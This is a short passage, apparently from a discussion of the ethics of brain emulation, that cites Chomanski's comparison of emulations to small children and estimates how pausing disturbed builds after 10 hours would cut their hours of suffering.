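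Chomanski compares emulations to very small children because they would depend on their operators, though this dependence might never end. In the 100-build example, the operators could stop each disturbed build after 10 hours, save its state and study the recordings. The disturbed builds would still take up more than half of the running time (100 of 190 hours), but the hours of suffering would fall from 300–860 to 30–86.
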